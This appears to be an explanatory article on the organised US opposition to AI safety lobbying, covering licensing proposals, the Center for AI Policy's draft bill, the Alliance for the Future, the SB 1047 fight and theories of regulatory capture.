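# The organised opposition to AI safety lobbying in Washington

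## What did AI safety advocates ask Washington for?

The organised opposition to AI safety lobbying consists of US nonprofits, trade groups, investors and election committees that resist proposals to license or otherwise restrict advanced artificial intelligence. It took shape after 2023, and its members range from the Alliance for the Future, a small nonprofit launched in 2024, to Leading the Future, an election network active in the November 2026 midterms. They formed in response to AI safety advocates, and both sides receive AI money. The advocates lobby and campaign for rules to prevent severe harm from the most capable systems, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control over them.

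Licensing was the first proposal to alarm the opponents. It would require a developer to get the government's permission before training or releasing certain models. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, two senators from opposite parties and researchers at several think tanks supported the idea. That October, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that many of those think tanks shared a funder.

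### How a licence would work

Under a licensing regime, a developer whose planned model crosses a legal threshold must apply to an agency for a licence. The application describes the model and how the developer will guard against theft and misuse. The model is then tested for dangerous abilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a pathogen or break into computer networks. The agency can grant the licence, grant it with conditions or refuse it, and can withdraw it later if the developer breaks the terms. Registration is a much weaker duty, because the developer only has to tell the government what it is doing and can proceed without approval.

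Which models a rule covers depends on where its threshold is set. Models above it are usually called "frontier models", meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and lawmakers have mostly settled on the amount of computation used in training as the measure. California's statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A House bill of July 2026 uses the same number, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). An early safety proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Governance Framework Figure* (2023), also used it. Under that proposal, a national authority would approve a developer's safety plan in advance for models of that size.

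A developer can estimate how much computation a model will need before training starts, but nobody can measure the model's abilities until it exists. Rules that require permission to train therefore need something like a compute threshold, even though computation is a crude proxy for danger. If the rules only controlled release, regulators could use test results instead.

### From a hearing to a draft bill

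The most prominent call for licensing came on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses what rules they would want. According to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, Altman said he would start with an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. According to the transcript carried by Hygo News, he also proposed safety tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it can self-replicate, and audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency.

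Other parts of his testimony were looser. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes him as suggesting a "combination of licensing or registration requirements", which could be much weaker than a revocable licence. The Washington Times (2023) reported that he also told the senators he preferred thresholds based on capability to ones based on computing power.

The official transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, shows that some of those present found the occasion odd. Senator Richard Durbin summed up what he was hearing from industry as "stop me before I innovate again". The witnesses disagreed on a remedy. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted "precision regulation", meaning rules at the point where the technology meets society. Gary Marcus, a professor and critic of the industry, wanted a Cabinet-level organisation working full-time on AI. The law firm Pillsbury listed Durbin, Lindsey Graham,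 Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who supported a federal AI agency that day.

In September 2023 the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, published a framework for a law that would require two kinds of AI developer to get a licence. DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or "high risk" AI models* (2023) lists them as makers of "sophisticated general purpose AI models", with GPT-4 as the example, and makers of "models used in high-risk situations", with facial recognition as the example. An independent oversight body would run the scheme and could audit applicants, according to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*. Infradapt's *Senators Call for Government Oversight and Licensing of ChatGPT-Level AI* (2023) adds that applicants would have to test their models before deployment.

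The other headings covered lawsuits, exports, transparency and the protection of consumers and children. People would be able to sue AI companies for harms, and the companies could not use Section 230 as a defence, which protects online platforms from liability for what their users post.

The clause gave GPT-4 as an example, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, so it would have covered products already on the market. The second category could include specialised systems far smaller than any frontier model. The framework was still an outline, and Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) noted that Blumenthal hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" by the end of the year.

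An advocacy group got to the detail first. The Center for AI Policy, which had registered its first lobbyist in December 2023, released a full draft law on April 9, 2024, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents it as a framework of permits, hardware monitoring, liability and emergency powers under a new federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The draft had no sponsor in Congress. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *RTFB*, went through it section by section; he shares its aims and faults much of the drafting. The bill sorts AI systems into four tiers:

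| Tier | Which systems | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Under 10^24 operations in the final training run | Nothing |
| Medium concern | 10^24 operations or more, if no higher tier applies | Register the training plan in advance, test monthly, and stop and report on reaching 80% on any listed benchmark |
| High concern | A capability that could pose major security risks, or a place at or near the frontier | Obtain permits |
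| Extremely high concern | For the agency to define within 12 months | Meet deployment rules that the agency writes within 30 months |

The lower line sits at a hundredth of the 10^26 figure that later became standard, and thezvi thought it too low.

A developer in the high-concern tier would need four permits, one each for the hardware, the training run, possession of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can run), and deployment to a particular set of users. A substantial change to the model would require a new application. To get a training permit, the developer would have to state its maximum computing budget and the capabilities it intends, explain why they are safe, and say how it would halt training if the model turned out stronger than predicted. To get a deployment permit, it would have to offer evidence that the system is "robustly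 aligned", meaning that it reliably does what its makers intend, and address risks such as bioweapons, hacking and self-replication.

Three randomly selected judges, assisted by private technical evaluators, score each application within 60 days. They can approve it, attach conditions, ask for revisions or reject it. The applicant can then go to an appeals board, and after that to the courts. Makers of self-driving cars, weather models, search engines and similar products get a fast-track form of under two pages.

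The penalties and emergency powers were the parts most likely to frighten readers. Anyone who trained a model after being refused a permit would commit a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. In an emergency, the president could suspend permits, seize model weights or impose a general moratorium for up to a year, and longer with the consent of Congress. Green-Lowe, the Center's director, wrote in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that emergency measures would lapse after two months without presidential approval, not six as a critic had said.

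thezvi, who read the proposal favourably, still found serious problems with it. He pointed out that an agency could use the "reputation" part of an applicant's score to turn away newcomers or deny Elon Musk a permit. He also found that developers of open models, who publish the weights for anyone to download, would automatically fail most of the deployment criteria because they cannot trace their users, shut the model down or stop others from modifying it. The agency would have to weigh the benefits of openness and make no automatic determinations, but he could not see how an open model in the high-concern tier would ever pass. An opponent, Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the whole scheme an unconstitutional "system of prior restraint", the legal term for making people get permission before they speak or publish.

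By then licensing was already losing ground in Congress. Politico reported in April 2024 that Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell planned a bill to license the deployment of advanced models, according to IAPP's *US senators to introduce legislation creating licensing regime for 'advanced' AI systems* (2024). But that spring the R Street Institute, a think tank that dislikes licensing, noted with relief in its *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2024) that most major new bills avoided it. In July the Center for AI Policy was itself asking for less. Its *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) proposed cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection. The group returned to permits in a revised bill the following April, this time based on private audits, according to its *Model Legislation* (2025).

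The companies' own positions have since moved in opposite directions. In June 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners", Politico reported. Three years later Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that fails. OpenAI's federal framework, published eight days earlier, has an evaluator with no power to block anything, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The agency Altman described to Senator Kennedy would have had much more power.

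### The case for licensing

The advocates' argument starts with AI companies' incentives. In the Center for AI Policy's release, Green-Lowe said that private AI companies "lack the right incentives to address this risk fully", and that leading developers had admitted this. A company that delays a model for more testing bears the whole cost of the delay and may lose customers to a rival that did not wait. If a model helps someone build a weapon, most of the damage falls on people who never did business with the company.

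Courts can correct this sort of problem when the harm is modest and the company can pay for it afterwards. The advocates doubt that this works for a catastrophe, or for a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers and cannot be recalled, so they insist on a check before release. The Future of Life Institute wants developers to have to prove that an advanced system is fit for release, and wants independent auditors to have the authority to prohibit the release if they find a significant unresolved risk.

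At the U.S. Senate hearing, Durbin said that Congress had given online platforms "breathing space" in their early years and that he was not happy with the result. Marcus argued there that a dedicated body with technical staff was needed because of the number of risks and the pace of change. An agency can also revise its tests as it learns, which is the main reason the Center's bill leaves so much to the regulator's discretion. That discretion is much of what critics dislike about the bill.

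The findings of a December 2024 Senate bill cite warnings from the Defense Department, the intelligence community and others that advanced AI could enable the development of biological and chemical weapons. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) says the bill proposed a review office and a ban on deploying risky models, and lists it as defunct. The warnings came from people in a position to know, and they concerned what future models might do. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, asked in Politico what the basis for such claims was and how likely they were to come true.

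Much of the dispute depends on that probability. thezvi concedes that anyone who sees little catastrophic risk in future systems should oppose every version of the Center's bill. Those who do see that risk are left to argue about what burdens are acceptable and how far to trust an agency. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a recent paper from the safety advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), claims that the Trump administration already prevents releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". If that is right, the government is blocking releases without the published tests and appeals that a licensing statute could provide.

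### The network that Politico described

The advocates had unusual access for such a new cause. Politico traced much of it to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose donors pay for much AI safety work. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology specialists in government offices and think tanks.

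By October 2023 there were more than a dozen AI fellows. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three who led on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal had one who came straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and on two congressional committees involved in AI rules.

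The grants to think tanks were far larger. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021. RAND, a research organisation with a long history of government work, got $15.5 million in the spring of 2023, about a third of it for AI risk and the rest for biosecurity.

Some people at these institutions did argue for licences. CSET says its executive director told a House committee in June 2023 that a new agency might be needed "to license AI software". RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, recommended licensing to Congress. In an April 2023 email, his colleague Jeff Alstott wrote that he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Politico the proposal was not yet final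 and that the grants had no bearing on its recommendations.

Ethics specialists objected to the fellowships. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said it was a conflict of interest for fellows to work on issues where their funder has policy interests. He pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

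Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said it did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or steer them to particular offices. He described Horizon as independent of Open Philanthropy by then, but did not answer when the reporter asked what share of its money Open Philanthropy still provided.

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said that his organisation had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows and that many of its grantees did not share its worries about catastrophe. He called the suggestion of a financial motive "misguided"; the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work, and Moskovitz promised to put any return on Anthropic back into philanthropy. Levine answered the charge that licences protect incumbents by saying that rules for frontier models would burden the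 richest companies and leave smaller ones alone.

These replies do not fit easily with an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said there that it valued ideological diversity. Politico makes a solid case about the fellows' funding and placement, but a weaker one about their effect on policy. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and the clearest example of someone pressing Congress for licences is Alstott, who worked at RAND. Horizon kept recruiting fellows after the article appeared. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

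### Lobbyists, nonprofits and super PACs

A fellowship of this kind is not lobbying in the legal sense. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work in Congress or federal agencies, as Lazzaro (2023) pointed out in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Most of the contest between safety advocates and their opponents has taken place through three other channels, which differ mainly in what the public can see.

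Registered lobbying is the oldest method. People paid to press officials on a client's behalf must register and regularly report their clients, their issues and the money involved. According to figures from these reports cited by Lazzaro, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. That total covers every subject on which the companies lobby.

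A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may lobby without limit and need not publish its donors. It may also spend on elections, as long as politics is not its main activity. Charities under section 501(c)(3) may lobby only within limits and may not campaign for or against candidates.

A super PAC exists to influence elections. It may raise and spend unlimited sums, but it must disclose its donors and may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. When a 501(c)(4) nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the public filing names the nonprofit, but the nonprofit's own donors can stay anonymous. Lazzaro traces the surge in super PAC spending to the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision.

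## What was the Alliance for the Future, and what did it want?

The Alliance for the Future is a small Washington nonprofit that opposes AI licensing and what its founders called "the escalating panic around AI". It started in early 2024. By March 18 its executive director, Brian Chau, was promoting its views on a podcast. He warned in CSPI's *The Threat of AI Regulation with Brian Chau* (2024) that regulation could halt AI as it had halted nuclear power. The group is a 501(c)(4), so its donors can stay anonymous.

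Chau had studied pure mathematics and worked as a machine learning engineer, and he wrote a newsletter about AI. According to Alliance for the Future's *About Us*, the chairman is Perry Metzger, a computer scientist who runs an AI startup. The other board members are Jon Askonas, who teaches politics at the Catholic University of America, and Guillaume Verdon, the chief executive of Extropic, an AI hardware startup. Metzger and Verdon therefore had a business interest in AI's growth, although they ran startups rather than the established firms that the group accused of wanting protection. The team page lists no donors or budget.

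### Effective accelerationism

Verdon is also a founder of effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible and opposes restrictions on it. He introduced it on Twitter in May 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, a play on Jeff Bezos. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* quotes him as calling the movement a direct product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". Many who saw the post asked what it meant.

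Writers disagree about where the movement's ideas came from. The *Quarterly Activities Update Q4 2023* from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank where Askonas is a senior fellow, describes it as a response to effective altruism and that movement's warnings about AI. *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism*, a hostile account from Tech Policy Press, links it to Nick Land and Curtis Yarvin, who promoted an older and openly anti-democratic accelerationism. Both accounts could be true, since the movement could have taken its name from the older accelerationism and still have formed in opposition to effective altruism. The quarrel with effective altruism matters more in Washington, where funders tied to effective altruism pay for AI safety work.

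Accelerationists rallied around the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in late 2023. Askonas interviewed him about it for the Foundation's podcast. Sam Hammond, the Foundation's senior economist, wrote a critique, so views of Andreessen's programme differed even within a think tank friendly to technology.

At the launch, an interviewer asked Chau whether he was running an effective accelerationist nonprofit. He said the movement had positions on the meaning of life and the future of humanity, while the Alliance was a practical organisation. Transformer's *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau has history of racist, sexist remarks*, however, called the Alliance and the movement closely linked and reported that Verdon has said he is indifferent to the idea of human extinction. The Alliance's own manifesto is much more conventional. It quotes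 Andreessen with approval, but most of it is familiar American libertarianism, calling for fewer permits, more competition and punishment for people who do harm.

### The manifesto and its opponents

The Alliance for the Future began its manifesto by blaming decades of stagnation for the loss of the American dream and for "zero-sum" politics. It expected AI to reverse this, but only if politicians let it. The group quoted the investor Peter Thiel in rejecting the idea that technology has a momentum of its own. It warned that a well-funded opposition could "strangle AI in its crib" or leave it in the hands of a few well-connected people. The group said it opposed all forms of regulatory capture, by which it meant new agencies and licensing schemes that lock out competitors.

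It also accused activists of calling for "dystopian" measures to slow or stop AI, and attributed these measures to established research centres, universities and think tanks backed by billions of dollars. The prison terms and emergency powers in the Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) might fit that description. The Center posted the draft law on March 11, 2024, a month before its formal release.

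The rest of the accusation is less accurate. The Center was a new advocacy group. RAND and CSET were established institutions, but some of their staff recommended licences, which are much milder than seizing model weights. Politico reported Open Philanthropy grants to those two organisations that add up to about $112 million, so "billions" describes the fortune behind the grants better than the money that had reached Washington.

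### Is licensing AI like licensing statistics?

The manifesto's main objection to licensing is that AI is "a process, not an object". AI, it argues, covers a wide range of statistical methods that turn information into output, from a program one engineer could write in a night to ChatGPT, and nearly every company will use some of them within decades. To license AI, officials would have to go into each company and supervise what software it downloads and what formulas its staff write down. The Alliance called this "completely infeasible" and compared it with regulating statistics or economics.

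This is the manifesto's weakest argument against the licensing bills of the time. The advocates reply that they were not trying to license AI in general. Another opponent, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, had said that the Center's bill would regulate harmless systems such as weather forecasting, and Green-Lowe answered that the bill explicitly exempts them. That slightly overstates the exemption, since makers of such products would still file the fast-track form. But the program that an engineer writes in a night would fall in the bill's lowest tier and face no duty.

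Other bills drew a similar line, including SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of very large models. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that it covered only models costing more than $100 million in computing power to train. No ordinary company doing statistics spends that much on a single training run.

The argument is stronger against rules that depend on how a system is used. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework would have required licences for models "used in high-risk situations", whatever their size. That might include a bank's credit score or a hospital's triage formula, where AI is hard to separate from ordinary statistics. Chau made this case more carefully in his launch interview than the manifesto does. He said lawmakers think of ChatGPT when they write rules, but the rules then apply to duller uses in logistics and data analysis.

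### Punishing the act and not the tool

The Alliance's strongest argument is that the law should punish people who commit crimes with a technology and leave its inventors and other users alone. Fraud, identity theft and child pornography are crimes whatever technology the criminal uses, and the group wanted to keep it that way. If someone hacks a company with a program written in C++, the courts punish the hacker, not the inventors of the programming language. Nobody prosecutes the inventor of email for an email scam either.

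This fairly describes how American law treats most general-purpose tools. The approach has practical advantages, because the burden falls on wrongdoers and officials do not have to guess in advance which uses will turn out badly. Chau did not oppose all new legislation. He told his interviewer that it was not worth harming the vast majority of users, who are innocent, to reach a few bad actors, but that he would support, or at least not oppose, a law that targeted bad actors with negligible harm to everyone else.

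Safety advocates reply that punishment comes after the harm, which is too late if the harm is a pandemic. American law already regulates some such risks in advance. *AISN #31*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, describes the federal programme that oversees dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories need a licence to work with them, even at the earliest stages of research. By 2016 regulators had suspended or revoked the licences of at least 10 of about 300 entities for breaking federal standards.

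The newsletter concludes that risky behaviour would have been common without the programme. That is plausible, but the figure only shows that some laboratories broke the rules, and nobody can count the accidents the programme may have prevented. The programme also relies on checklists and a fixed list of substances. This weakness would be worse for AI, because a regulator cannot list a future model's abilities the way it can list the anthrax bacterium.

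Still, the example refutes the Alliance's principle as a universal rule. The remaining disagreement is over whether a frontier model is more like a programming language or a pathogen. The programming language is the better comparison for scams and forged pictures, because the damage is limited and there is a culprit to prosecute. It is a much worse comparison for help with biological weapons, since a person planning mass murder may not fear prison. The principle also does little to address the risk that a system will escape its developer's control, because there may be no criminal, only a company that made a mistake and cannot pay for the damage.

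The manifesto's historical examples are also awkward for its case. It lists cars and vaccines among technologies that people once wanted to stop. Both flourished even though drivers need licences and vaccines need federal approval before sale.

### Defence, free speech and open models

On national security, the Alliance wrote that America is never more than a decade away from losing its technological lead to its adversaries. It pointed out that many ordinary technologies are "dual-use", with both civilian and military uses. For example, the transmitter in a phone differs little from the one on a remotely detonated bomb. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had used the same term for the most capable models. The Alliance warned that restricting those models would lead to the loss of American lives as well as money.

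The group's reasoning is that the armed forces draw on the knowledge and trained people that civilian companies build up, so a rule that slows the companies eventually weakens the forces. Each step is reasonable, but the size of the effect depends on how long a licence takes and what it prevents, and the group estimated neither. Supporters of licensing also see a security benefit in it, because a developer would have to show how it protects its model weights from theft, and the most likely thieves include the adversaries those forces would face.

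The Alliance called AI the free-speech issue of the decade. As evidence, it pointed to Google, which had just faced an outcry over political bias in its Gemini model. An anonymous insider had told the publication Pirate Wires that engineers spent about half their time on diversity. The Alliance blamed the government for this, and claimed that Google's technical paper on Gemini cites the Biden order as a reason for its content policies.

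The sentence it quoted from Google's paper does not support that. Google wrote that it had selected "external groups" for their expertise in various areas, including areas named in the order, in voluntary commitments to the White House and in the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety. The sentence is about whom Google consulted, not what Gemini may say or draw. The insider's account also describes internal decisions that Google could have made without an order from Washington.

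The First Amendment provided a better legal argument. Lawyers had told Chau that it protects the code and data of open models and probably the weights too, though he acknowledged more dispute about the weights. If courts agreed, a rule requiring permission to publish weights would face a serious constitutional challenge.

The Alliance's strongest case was for open models. It wrote that training a large model such as Meta's Llama 2 costs tens of millions of dollars in hardware, but that anyone can adapt the model afterwards. Open release therefore avoids duplicate spending and lets talented engineers take part without a rich employer. It also lets outsiders inspect the software, which helps people find security flaws. The group quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who compared a diversity of models to a diversity of newspapers.

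In reply to a similar complaint, Green-Lowe said that the Center's bill exempts open-source projects from application fees and tells regulators to apply the safety rules fairly. But waiving the fee does little for an applicant who cannot qualify, and even Zvi Mowshowitz, who favours the bill, could not see how an open model in the high-concern tier would qualify. The Alliance was right that strict licensing conflicts with open release of the most capable models. The advocates see the impossibility of withdrawing an open model after release as a reason to accept that conflict.

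A last argument in the manifesto was aimed at conservatives who blame automation for the loss of meaningful work. The Alliance argued that the past twenty years were an anomaly, and that over the longer run machines had replaced deadly jobs with better ones. It expected AI to take over tax filings, call centres and compliance paperwork, which it called soulless, but the only evidence it gave for this forecast was historical.

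### The campaign against California's bill

The Alliance first applied these ideas in California, where it campaigned against SB 1047 in 2024. Chau called the bill "doomsday-driven" in Reason, a libertarian magazine. In his newsletter, From the New World, he published a campaign page that listed critical analyses by other writers. On that page he warned that the state could be captured by an "extreme ideology" backed by big tech donors, and named Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, published by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, lists the Alliance among the bill's opponents, along with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several trade associations, all of them larger organisations.

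According to Transformer, the Alliance's call to action falsely warned of an "unaccountable" Frontier Model Division "with police powers" that could jail developers for the "thoughtcrime" of doing AI research. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, also denied Chau's claim that legislators had "fast tracked" it.

Others did this too. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) found that opponents had misstated several provisions, including those on perjury, the "kill switch" and which developers were covered. Perjury requires a deliberate lie, so a developer who made an honest mistake about a model's safety would not have committed it. The Assembly committee explained that developers would only need to be able to shut down models they control, so the kill switch requirement would not extend to copies of an open model that other people had downloaded.

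Transformer's article was mostly about Chau. It reported a history of racist and sexist remarks and quoted posts in which he called the United States a "Black Supremacist country" and described single women as "leftover". It also found that he had falsely called George Floyd a domestic abuser in a post about AI deepfakes. Chau did not respond to its request for comment. The remarks don't affect whether licensing is a good idea, but Chau was the public face of a new group that needed allies. Politico had featured him several times, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had endorsed him. Transformer said there was no suggestion that either knew about the remarks.

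Chau had left by March 2026, when the team page listed him as a former executive director without giving a date or reason for his departure. Metzger, the chairman, signed the group's letter to Senate leaders on May 28, 2025, which may mean the post was already vacant, though a chairman can sign such a letter at any time. The team page lists no successor. Neil Siefring, a senior fellow and former senior staffer in the House of Representatives, has since written and signed for the group.

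### From a manifesto to coalition letters

By 2025 the Alliance was working on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In May a House committee approved a moratorium on new state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The group endorsed the moratorium the next day in *Why We Need Federal Preemption on AI*. In a letter to the leaders of both parties and the two senior members of the Commerce Committee, it then urged the Senate to keep the measure (Alliance for the Future, 2025). It argued that states could still enforce laws that apply regardless of technology, such as those on consumer protection and civil rights. This applied the old principle of punishing the act and not the tool to a different bill.

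The Senate took the moratorium out. Alliance for the Future's *After Reconciliation* called this a "serious loss" and promised to continue. In January 2026 Siefring signed the *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), in which Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, and its allies asked Congress for temporary preemption. Chilson, the critic whom Green-Lowe had answered, also signed. Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* argued that complicated and inconsistent rules favour large incumbents, which can afford the lawyers. The group had made much the same argument about licensing in 2024.

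Other positions had changed. The manifesto had treated AI as too broad a category to regulate, like statistics. A moratorium on "AI-specific" state laws only works if a statute can define AI, and the Alliance now wanted "smart, enforceable federal standards" as well. In its statement after the Senate vote, it compared AI with aviation safety and nuclear research, which nobody would leave to individual states. Federal agencies require advance approval in both fields, and Chau had used nuclear power as his example of what regulation can destroy. The comparison was about which level of government should make the rules, so it does not commit the group to licensing, though it makes it harder to argue that licensing an important technology is absurd.

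The Alliance's tone also softened. In 2024 it had written of "techno-nihilists" and "fearmongers", but its later list of principles, *The Case for Human Centered Acceleration*, accepts "sensible guardrails" and adjustments based on evidence. In an essay for the group, *The Most Pro-Human Position on Artificial Intelligence*, Siefring wrote that fears about dignity and lost jobs deserve a serious hearing, and that powerful systems require clear rules and accountability. He was answering unnamed organisations that had begun to call themselves "pro-human". The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which also uses that label, came out of a January meeting in New Orleans and condemns a "race to replace" people with machines.

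The change suited the politics of the time. About 15 months after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Leicht wrote in *Failing the Future* that accelerationists were losing ground in Washington and needed to moderate, which the Alliance had already begun to do. Its new language is still vague, however. Siefring asks for safeguards where risks are "credible and serious" but does not say which risks qualify, and neither he nor the list of principles names a safety rule the group would support. A lawmaker could not tell from either text how the Alliance would respond to a particular bill.

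Alliance for the Future was still publishing in early 2026. On March 16 its home page, *Recent Community*, led with the two essays and the group's explanation of the coalition letter.

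## Is safety lobbying a form of regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture is the bending of regulation to serve a regulated industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense. The Alliance for the Future accused safety advocates of it in 2024, but others had got there first. The investor Marc Andreessen made the charge three weeks after Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, and academic critics of the industry made a version of it that autumn. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, directed it at Anthropic. The argument goes roughly like this:

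1. The cost of complying with a safety rule is largely fixed. A company needs the lawyers, tests and paperwork whether it has fifty customers or fifty million, so the rule weighs most on small firms and new entrants.
2. Leading developers have asked for regulation.
3. The groups that lobby for safety rules share donors and staff with some of those developers.
4. So the rules would protect the leading developers from competition, and are meant to.

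The charge of regulatory capture combines the claim that a rule would protect incumbents with the claim that someone intends that result. The first depends on what the rule costs, whom it covers and who enforces it. The evidence for the second is mostly about money and personal ties. Critics often offer evidence for one claim and conclude the other. A rule can shield big companies even if everyone who campaigned for it was sincere, and it may still be worth having if it prevents enough harm.

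### Stigler's theory

The idea of regulatory capture comes from *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler. He argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit", whereas many people at the time thought that governments regulated industries mainly to protect the public. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but people now associate the phrase with it.

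Stigler started from the fact that the state can coerce people and a company cannot, and asked what an industry would want the state to do for it. He reasoned that limiting new firms makes an industry's gains last, while a cash subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. He therefore predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In interstate trucking, the number of licensed carriers had fallen even though freight had grown enormously and more than 5,000 applications for certificates came in every year.

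Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson to explain how a small industry can beat a large public in a democracy. A small group of producers can organise, lobby and finance campaigns more easily than millions of consumers can (ProMarket, 2021). Stigler's example was the quota on imported oil, which cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. He thought voters would have rejected it in a direct vote if they had known the cost.

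Stigler's theory has limits that matter for AI. Fifty years after his article appeared, a contributor to ProMarket listed overclaiming first among its weaknesses and cited its most famous line as the main example. Stigler himself allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. He also found that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, while the largest could import only 3.8%. A safety bill that exempts small developers would fit that pattern.

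Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's work, takes a less absolute view. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepts that some rules make people safer on balance but also reduce competition. Established drug companies can bear the cost of proving to the Food and Drug Administration that a medicine works far better than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the business. Both cases support the claim that safety rules can reduce competition, whatever the motives behind them.

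Licensing resembles the airline certificate more than any other AI proposal so far. An agency that grants licences can turn newcomers away, which gives incumbents a reason to seek its favour. A requirement to publish a safety plan gives nobody that power. Stigler's theory is therefore a much better objection to the licensing bills of 2023 and 2024 than to the later disclosure laws.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

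Stigler's account leaves little room for people who sincerely want a rule. Bruce Yandle included them in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), which he wrote while executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. He had earlier reviewed proposed regulations for another federal body. He had expected to teach regulators some economics, but found that many already knew it and that companies sometimes feared he would get rid of costly rules.

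His example was the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to shut for the day. A politician who votes for these laws can please both groups while citing only the Baptists' reasons.

Yandle added in a later article, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), that a lasting rule needs both the Baptists, who supply the moral case, and the bootleggers, who supply money. He also stressed that the bootleggers care about details. They want a ban on Sunday sales but would have no use for a ban on Sunday drinking. Yandle's clues to their influence include stricter standards for new firms than for existing ones, "grandfather" clauses that exempt firms already in business, and rules that prescribe a technology some firms already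 use.

His best example is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required expensive scrubbers at every new coal-fired power plant, even those burning clean coal. Eastern producers of dirty coal celebrated along with most environmental groups, while miners of cleaner western coal lost much of their advantage.

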